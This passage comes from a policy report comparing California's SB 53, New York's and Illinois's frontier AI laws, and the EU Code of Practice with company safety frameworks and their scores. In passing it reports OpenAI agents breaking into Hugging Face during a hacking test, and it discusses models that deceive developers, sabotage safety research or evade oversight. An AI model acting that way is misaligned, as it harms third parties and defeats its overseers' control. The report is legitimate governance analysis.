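SB 53 probably rules out frameworks vague enough to be useless. A document that promised only "appropriate steps" on all ten topics would hardly describe how the company defines its thresholds, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty against the company for failing to publish a compliant document. But nobody yet knows how much detail is enough. Ziosi et al. list the level of detail among the choices that California still has to make, and SB 53 gives no state agency an express power to prescribe it.

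Publication also helps, because journalists, customers and competitors can read a framework and complain if it is empty. A company that replaces a firm promise with a soft one also has to publish its reasons. But public pressure, like legal enforcement, works best on precise promises, because it is much easier to show that a company skipped a test it had named than that its testing was not "appropriate".

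The ban on false statements probably constrains companies more, because it applies to the transparency report as well as the framework. However loosely a company words its framework, it must summarise what it assessed for each model and what it found. If its staff spent two hours on testing and the report called this an extensive evaluation, the company could be liable for a misleading statement. Accurately reporting two hours of testing would be lawful, though it would embarrass the company.

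SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground doesn't depend on the framework, so an employee could report a dangerous release even if the framework was too vague for anyone to breach. The company may not retaliate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

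The Attorney General would learn of the danger from all this, but SB 53 might still provide no grounds for a penalty if the company had followed a framework that was vague from the start and had told no lies. The replies therefore address dishonesty and concealment more than vagueness.

The EU's Code of Practice may partly make up for the lack of pressure on companies to be specific, since it requires signatories to define systemic risk tiers. But a company could put the detail in the full text it gives the AI Office and keep its public California framework general.

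According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this may overstate the exclusion. The exclusion applies only when a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking.

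A framework could still have created liability where the reporting rules did not. It has to cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. If a company promised in its framework that test environments would have no route to the internet and then left one open, the Attorney General could pursue the broken promise whether or not anyone had to report the incident. A promise of "appropriate containment" would give the Attorney General a far weaker case. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, though The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the change could pass before the legislative session ended.

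### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 was about how to interpret a company's own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had broken that framework and therefore the law. The group argued that the "High" level required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before the release.

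OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model. The company's tests had not shown long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed with that result. But OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

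The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The allegation remains unproven, and Nolan reported no enforcement action.

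SB 53 doesn't settle whether a court should accept any reasonable reading that a company gives of its own framework, or read the published text as an ordinary reader would. Ambiguous drafting would protect the company under the first approach, much as vague drafting does, but under the second it would be a risk, which would give companies a reason to write clearly. The law's good-faith exception covers statements, not failures to comply, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might still be liable, though perhaps for a smaller penalty.

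Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the Attorney General would need the dated results of the proxy tests and the Safety Advisory Group's conclusions to confirm that the company complied.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they brought the Act close to California's SB 53 and cut its maximum penalties by 90%, leaving a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

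Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. New York and Illinois use the same computation and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ten framework topics as California. The three laws differ mainly in timing and detail.

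| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Treatment of the ten topics | Describe the company's approach | Describe "in detail" how the company handles them | Describe the company's approach |
| Alternative to quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | Any reasonable schedule the company sets | A schedule the state office accepts | A schedule the state agency accepts |
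| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Duties a designated federal standard can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) addresses the problem of vague promises with the words "in detail", so a framework that satisfies California may not be detailed enough for New York from January 2027. The Act also lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services make rules, which the office could perhaps use to explain what "in detail" means. If a company publishes one framework for all three states, it will probably write it to New York's standard, and the Attorney General of California could then hold the company to the more detailed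 promises. The company could instead write a separate version for New York, but the public could compare the two.

New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the new office and pay a share of the office's running costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts for official inquiries. The office can use it to identify which companies to watch, but the statement contains no evidence of how they manage risk.

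Illinois gives much more weight to federal standards than California does. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole Act, including the framework duty. The federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act's and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

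### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of the start of December 2026, no federal statute overrides these laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The executive order can't repeal SB 53, and the task force would have to persuade a court to block the law.

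Congress could override the state laws but has not agreed on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state frontier laws.

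The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it to override only less stringent state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, which probably makes the weaker form of override more likely to pass. If it passed, someone would have to decide whether, for example, New York's requirement for a detailed framework was stricter than the federal rule. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it. Until Congress acts, a developer that ignored the state laws in the hope that federal law would override them would be taking a considerable risk.

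### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes a duty closer to Europe's than to California's. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set in the implementing decree and the same as California's. The company responsible must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's lifecycle, and set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A company's existing framework could help describe the risk-management system, but not show the results. Article 32 does not require the company to publish a framework, and it does not limit the company's duty to promises it has chosen to make. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the fine for disobeying is at most 30 million won, about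 $20,000.

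## How closely company documents match the legal criteria

Two studies of company frameworks can give opposite impressions, though their findings are compatible. In one, the best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. The other found that at least five companies had already published something relevant to most of the safety measures in a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. Neither study covers the documents that companies have since written specifically to satisfy the law.

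### Scoring the frameworks

The low scores come from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one as promised at the AI Seoul Summit. The 65 scoring criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have managed severe risks for decades.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds known and unknown risks and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model had exceeded that level. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

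A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial answer with few details, and so on up to 100%. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones, so a company that says it "will" pause development when its safeguards fall short would outscore one that says it "may consider" pausing, even if both would pause in practice. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency across companies. They published more than 100,000 words of reasoning covering every score, so a company that objects to a score can look up the reasoning for it.

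| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
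| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which came third. The authors disclose this.

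The last row shows the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best provision on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion, then combined these scores with the usual weights. The result is 54%, three times the median, and they conclude that higher scores are feasible now. That seems right for any single provision, because at least one company has already adopted it, but it is less certain that one company could adopt all of them at once. Even a company that did would fall well short of the benchmark, which the researchers call aspirational.

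Governance has the widest gap between typical and best practice, with a median score of 20% against a possible 75%. The paper suggests that companies can borrow governance arrangements from other industries, whereas people are still developing the methods for analysing risks from frontier AI. If so, a company has less excuse for a poor score on governance than on risk analysis.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to companies improving their own risk management than to outsiders holding them to account. A company's safety team can work with a phrase like "as appropriate" because its members can ask colleagues what it means and settle the details later. A regulator who has only the document can't verify a commitment that leaves the company so much discretion, or assess a safeguard that the company has promised to develop but not yet specified. Unclear governance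 also gives outsiders less reason to expect the company to apply its rules consistently.

The paper acknowledges that some of this discretion may be pragmatic, given how uncertain the technology is. But a company that relies on its framework as evidence of compliance is using it for outside accountability, and the paper found frameworks weakest for that purpose.

### Counting precedents

The more encouraging result comes from *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report published by an AI governance group at Oxford University in July 2025, also with Lily Stelling as lead author. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked from the third draft of the Code, whose safety and security section had sixteen commitments instead of the final ten. They searched more than a dozen companies' public documents, including safety frameworks and model cards (documents that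 describe a particular model), for passages relevant to each measure.

For most measures, Stelling and colleagues found relevant quotes from at least five companies. They also list the measures for which they found fewer than three. They state that the report does not indicate legal compliance.

The Oxford researchers counted precedents, whereas the SaferAI researchers scored how strong and complete each company's commitments were. Suppose a measure calls for outside experts to test a model before release. One company promises to hire independent testers for every release, and four others write that they "may" seek outside input. The Oxford researchers could find relevant quotes from all five. The SaferAI researchers would give the first company a high score and the other four low scores, so the median would also be low.

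Coverage would look patchy even without this difference in strength. If exactly five out of thirteen companies had relevant text on each measure, the average company would have text on only 38% of the measures. The Oxford result pools the whole industry, so the closest SaferAI figure is probably the 54% for combined best practice, not the 18% median. The Oxford researchers also used model cards, which the SaferAI researchers excluded because a model card may record what a company did once rather than what it has committed to keep doing.

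Precedents are still useful to a regulator, because the Code requires state-of-the-art methods and a signatory will struggle to argue that a practice is unworkable if five competitors have already described it. But the AI Office could not use the mapping to conclude that any particular company follows the Code.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with severe risks from AI and other technologies, grades companies on a range of safety practices. The winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for their safety frameworks, and Meta and xAI each a D+. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, three Chinese companies for which the institute found no public framework, received a D- or an F.

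For this edition, the Future of Life Institute set passages from the final Code beside summaries of each company's framework. Measure 3.3, which requires signatories to model systemic risks with state-of-the-art methods, appears beside what five companies wrote about risk modelling. The institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) makes the same comparison for Measure 8.3, on promoting a healthy risk culture inside the company.

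An entry in such a table shows that the company has text on the subject, but it doesn't mean that the company has met the measure. Under unknown risks, for example, the institute lists OpenAI's red teaming and bug bounties, which look for vulnerabilities and emerging threats across the company's systems. But the SaferAI researchers scored every company at 10% or less on its process for finding new kinds of risk.

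The two organisations also rank companies differently. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, but the institute graded Google DeepMind's framework much higher than Meta's. Stelling and colleagues explain that other ratings take in a wider range of evidence, such as safety research. That can't be the whole explanation, because the institute's grade is specifically for frameworks and uses the same four headings as the SaferAI study. The SaferAI researchers were stricter about discretionary wording, which they found more often in Google DeepMind's document, and this may account for much of the difference. A company's place in either ranking therefore depends partly on the graders' preferences.

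According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as the compliance deadlines in the US and EU approached. But the institute writes that these frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

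### Why a score is not a legal verdict

The SaferAI criteria resemble parts of the Code, but the researchers leave aligning the two to future work. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't measure the share of its legal duties that its framework meets. A company can score badly on a topic and still satisfy the law. For instance, an honest statement that it rarely uses outside assessors would probably be enough for SB 53 but would earn very few points from SaferAI.

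A high-scoring framework can also fall short of the Code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had the second-highest score, but its tracked risks do not include harmful manipulation, and under the Code, high scores in other areas would not make up for that omission.

All these studies also rely mainly on what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. That commitment would have earned the same credit whether or not xAI kept it. Conversely, a company with careful internal practices and a short public document will score lower than it deserves. The frameworks alone cannot show which companies score too high and which score too low.

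Several of the documents have changed since they were scored. The SaferAI researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The institute's winter edition used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which has since been updated to version 3.1. The scores apply only to the versions assessed, so a company should not cite them for a model it released under a later version.

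A document based on the law looks rather different from a voluntary policy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a frontier developer might write to address catastrophic risks. METR drew primarily on the Code and secondarily on its own survey of voluntary policies, yet it warns that the example may not fully adhere to the Code. A company that starts with its voluntary policy and hopes it meets the Code's requirements is in a weaker position.

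### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. It described much of the new framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. Earlier, when it announced its support for the EU Code, Anthropic wrote that the frameworks the Code requires build on its own policy.

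The two documents nevertheless cover different risks. In July 2026, Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names both cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, so a regulator with only the voluntary policy would not have Anthropic's thresholds for two of the main dangers in the statute. Anthropic studies cyber risk outside that policy.

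Anthropic's December announcement did not list harmful manipulation among its risks, but Anthropic had added it to the list by July. The EU may be the reason, since the Code mentions manipulation and SB 53 does not. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy left out highly persuasive models because Anthropic had concluded, after consulting experts, that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". If Anthropic did add manipulation because of the EU, a legal duty led it to formally assess a risk that it had previously chosen to leave out.

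The compliance framework covers more risks, but the SaferAI researchers found Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive overall. They therefore scored the policy, even though Anthropic had published the compliance framework by the time they finished their study. Anthropic's 34%, the highest score in the study, is thus for a document that the company does not use to comply with SB 53.

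### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

The SaferAI scores don't cover OpenAI's legal document either, because the company published it only in May 2026. This document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is OpenAI's California framework, so it has to describe the company's approach to SB 53's ten topics. It appears to contain at least a passage on each. The passage on internal use is brief. OpenAI says its risk process applies to models it uses internally "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

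OpenAI also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm in its Frontier Governance Framework than in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, which is close to California's thresholds. An accident that killed 200 people would count as severe under the legal document but might not under the voluntary one.

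OpenAI's figures do not exactly match California's definition. SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an incident that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the statutory number but not OpenAI's. This probably makes little difference, because OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including" and says elsewhere that it intends to cover all catastrophic risks under the statute.

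OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers more risks than its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, but is least developed on the risks it adds. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and lists nuclear and radiological threats and long-range autonomy as subjects for research. The Frontier Governance Framework includes all of these in its risk categories and adds harmful manipulation. OpenAI writes that it builds safeguards principally against biological and chemical threats. It also says that its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory", as do its tiers for loss of control, except where they concern self-improvement. The document covers all four of the Code's specified risks, but for several of them it contains mainly a plan to do more research.

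The two documents are close on the more familiar risks. The highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework describes nearly the same abilities as the "Critical" level that OpenAI assigned to Astra under its Preparedness Framework. But in the legal document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures suited to the model's capability and planned release, rather than listing particular safeguards for each tier. It also says that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

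This wording has different consequences in Europe and California. OpenAI's text gives no estimate of when its models will reach the next risk tier, and says only that the company "may from time to time" run lighter tests. In Europe, the text is only a summary, so the missing details could be in the version that the AI Office has. In California, the text is the framework itself. Because it says only that OpenAI "may" run lighter tests, the Attorney General would find it hard to show that the company broke a promise by skipping one.

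OpenAI published a further account of its compliance, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), on 31 July 2026, two days before the European Commission's enforcement powers began. The company points to its testing before release, its published system cards, its network of outside red teamers and its two frameworks. As an example of governance that adapts to new risks, it describes a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its cyber models.

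The account does not go through the Code measure by measure or report any results, so it would not serve as the gap analysis that the Commission suggests for companies outside the Code. OpenAI has signed the Code and does not need to publish one. But the account adds little evidence of compliance beyond listing where to look for it. It also uses cybersecurity as its main example without mentioning that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that month.

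### When the legal and voluntary promises differ

The framework that California can enforce against Anthropic or OpenAI is now most naturally read as the document each company wrote to comply with the state's law. If either company openly dropped a test that it had promised only in its voluntary policy, the Attorney General would probably have no claim for breach of the framework. If the company lied about dropping the test, the Attorney General could still have a claim, because the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements made outside the compliance document.

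The change could affect disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project based that complaint on the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework more than three months after the model's release. A watchdog making the same complaint about a new model would now have to show that the newer framework, which mostly promises "appropriate" safeguards, required the missing one. It might argue that the voluntary Preparedness Framework still counts, since OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. OpenAI could reply that referring readers to another document for more detail doesn't make that document part of the framework. SB 53 doesn't specify how much of a second document becomes part of a company's framework when the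 framework refers to it.

The separation also limits a benefit Anthropic saw in the law. In its December announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures companies can't quietly abandon their transparency practices as models improve or competition grows. Two months later, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It made the changes publicly and logged them, but SB 53's rules on changing a framework did not clearly apply because the policy was voluntary. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse changes in that version.

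Companies can reasonably argue for keeping the two documents separate. A company that faced a penalty for missing any published goal would have good reason to publish fewer goals. A separate voluntary policy lets it set ambitious goals, try new methods and drop the ones that fail. But the company may then put its most specific promises in the voluntary policy, which regulators can't enforce, and fill the enforceable document with general language.

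In Europe, separating the documents protects a company less, because Article 55 requires the company to mitigate systemic risks whatever it calls its policies. The AI Office could read the voluntary policy alongside the Safety and Security Framework. If a company described a safeguard as necessary in its policy but left it out of the Framework, officials could reasonably ask why.

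## Identifying and measuring the risks

The Code of Practice requires a signatory to identify the systemic risks its model might pose (Commitment 2) and to analyse each of them (Commitment 3). Company frameworks help with both tasks because they list categories of danger and describe tests for them. But most companies chose their first categories before any law applied to them. Their tests also mainly measure what a model can do, while the Code also requires an estimate of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

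### Finding the risks

Under Measure 2.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must always include four "specified" risks, even if it believes that its own model poses little danger:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to build.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
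- Cyber offence: the model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must also search for other risks. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples in Appendix 1. These include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. In doing so, it must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, as well as relevant information from the AI Office.

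The company then works out which risks on the list meet the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale. It also considers features such as how fast the harm would spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause it. It has to look at possible sources of the risk, which are the model's capabilities, its propensities (tendencies, such as deceiving users) and its affordances (what its surroundings make possible, such as access to tools).

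Discrimination shows how much judgement this involves. If many recruitment products use a company's model, a bias in the model could spread at scale. But much weaker models are biased too, so the company could argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. That argument would be harder to make about a model that can identify anonymous people from scattered traces they left online, if weaker models can't. The company might reject either risk, but it has to describe its identification process in the Model Report, where the AI Office can question it.

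For each risk it identifies, the company must develop scenarios in which the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). In a cyber offence scenario, a small criminal group might use the model to find flaws in hospital software and then demand a ransom. The scenario determines which abilities the company should test and whose skills its testers should match.

A framework's list of risks is weak evidence that a company carried out this process for a particular model, because it usually records an earlier judgement about the company's models in general. Google writes that it considers a wide range of risks, using internal lists, its own experts and outside research, and that it keeps looking for new ones, but its framework doesn't name any risks that Google considered and rejected. The AI Office couldn't tell from the framework alone whether Google had decided that loss of privacy was not a systemic risk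 or had never considered the question. Google's other policies deal with other risks, so one of them may contain the answer.

Meta's July 2025 framework set out a more definite procedure, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta holds workshops with experts to find new catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios, and designs new assessments if it finds any. But it then models only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable. Discrimination in hiring would probably fail this test, because it is an old problem and courts can often compensate its victims.

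The institute found that xAI's 2025 framework had no process specifically for unknown risks, and that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not require the company to carry one out before deployment. The SaferAI researchers gave every company a score of 10% or less on this point, which suggests that the weakness is common across the industry.

Companies may still find unexpected dangers while testing their models. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing, in which people explore a model without a fixed list of questions, to look for unexpected behaviours and the limits of what it can do. A record of what the testers tried and what surprised them would be much better evidence that a company actually looked for new risks than a sentence in its framework about remaining alert to them.

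### Which documents cover which risks

The table below compares the Code's four specified risks with SB 53 and with seven company documents. The entries for Meta and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute and describe the companies' frameworks of July and August 2025. Both companies have since published fuller versions.

| Document | CBRN | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
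|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| California SB 53 | Expert-level help with weapons | Evading the control of developer or user | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Not listed |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological only | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | No threshold | No threshold |
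| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chemical and biological tracked; the rest under research | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy under research | Tracked | Not tracked |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Three tiers | Listed, without tiers |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Thresholds | Thresholds for AI research; a lower one for stealth | Threshold | Exploratory threshold |
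| Meta, July 2025 | Chemical and biological | Not among its most urgent outcomes | Covered | Not among its most urgent outcomes |
| xAI, August 2025 | Chemical and biological threat models | Covered | Covered | Only a tendency to deceive users |

None of the company documents appears to have a separate category for fundamental rights. This is not necessarily a breach, because a company might search properly for systemic risks to fundamental rights and conclude that its model poses none. But it would have to show in some other way that it had searched.

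Two documents can also list the same risk but define it differently. SB 53 covers only cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, whereas the Code also covers models that help human attackers. A company that tested only for autonomous attacks might have enough evidence for SB 53 but would clearly have too little for the Code. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework combines the two approaches. Its middle tier for cyber offence covers help to small organisations. Under loss of control, the framework also includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, which is close to California's wording.

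OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That is a reasonable account of the difficulty, but the Code doesn't exempt nuclear risks on the grounds of secrecy. Its example methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials". A company could, for instance, test whether a model can solve unclassified engineering problems that need similar skills. OpenAI says it will continue to research these threats with national security officials, and the AI Office could reasonably ask what that research has produced.

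### Harmful manipulation

Companies have disagreed most visibly about manipulation. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models' persuasiveness in April 2025, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for manipulation to its own framework.

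OpenAI's decision was lawful at the time because the EU's duties did not yet apply. OpenAI now lists manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, but writes there that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three specified risks. This seems inconsistent with Measure 3.4, under which signatories estimate both for every systemic risk they identify, because they must always identify manipulation. The public text dates from May 2026, so OpenAI may have made progress since.

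OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than evaluations beforehand, because an influence operation needs fake accounts, a way to reach people and a receptive audience, and a test of the model alone can't reproduce all of that. This may be true of election interference. But monitoring detects a campaign only once it has begun, and the Code requires analysis before release as well as monitoring afterwards.

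Companies can also measure at least part of the risk in advance. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method that measures a model's efficacy (whether it succeeds in changing people's minds or behaviour) and its propensity (how readily it uses manipulative tactics). The researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign the participants to one of three groups. In two groups a model tries to influence them, either with or without explicit steering from the researchers, and the third group has no AI. Afterwards the researchers measure attitudes again and observe what participants choose to do.

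Random assignment is the main strength of this method, because it lets the researchers separate the model's influence from everything else that might change someone's mind. However, participants talk to the model only once, under artificial conditions, so the results can't show how many voters a hostile government could reach or whether the effect would last through a week of ordinary news. Google still calls its threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. A company would have to make several further assumptions to conclude from the experiment that a model had reached it.

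The AI Office seems to accept that the methods are unsettled. The European Commission meets companies that have signed the Code through its Signatory Taskforce. At its third meeting, the taskforce discussed how to define realistic scenarios for manipulation through chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. A signatory probably has some room to experiment with its methods, but it must still analyse the risk.

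### From capability to likely harm

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A capability threshold is only one step towards estimating risk, because how many people would misuse a capability, and how much damage they could do with it, depend largely on factors outside the model.

Under Measure 3.1 of the Code, the company gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, for example from incident databases, expert interviews, market research and forecasts. Under Measure 3.2, it evaluates the model. Measure 3.3 requires it to model the risk by tracing the paths from the model to the harm, starting from the scenarios it developed earlier. Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate probability and severity. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk but doesn't prescribe any of these steps.

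OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra shows what a threshold test can establish. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. After further tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level.

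This is a serious finding about capability, but it doesn't show how many attackers would get access to Astra, how many attacks would succeed that would otherwise have failed, or what those attacks would cost. A very simple risk model makes the gap clear:

Extra harm per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

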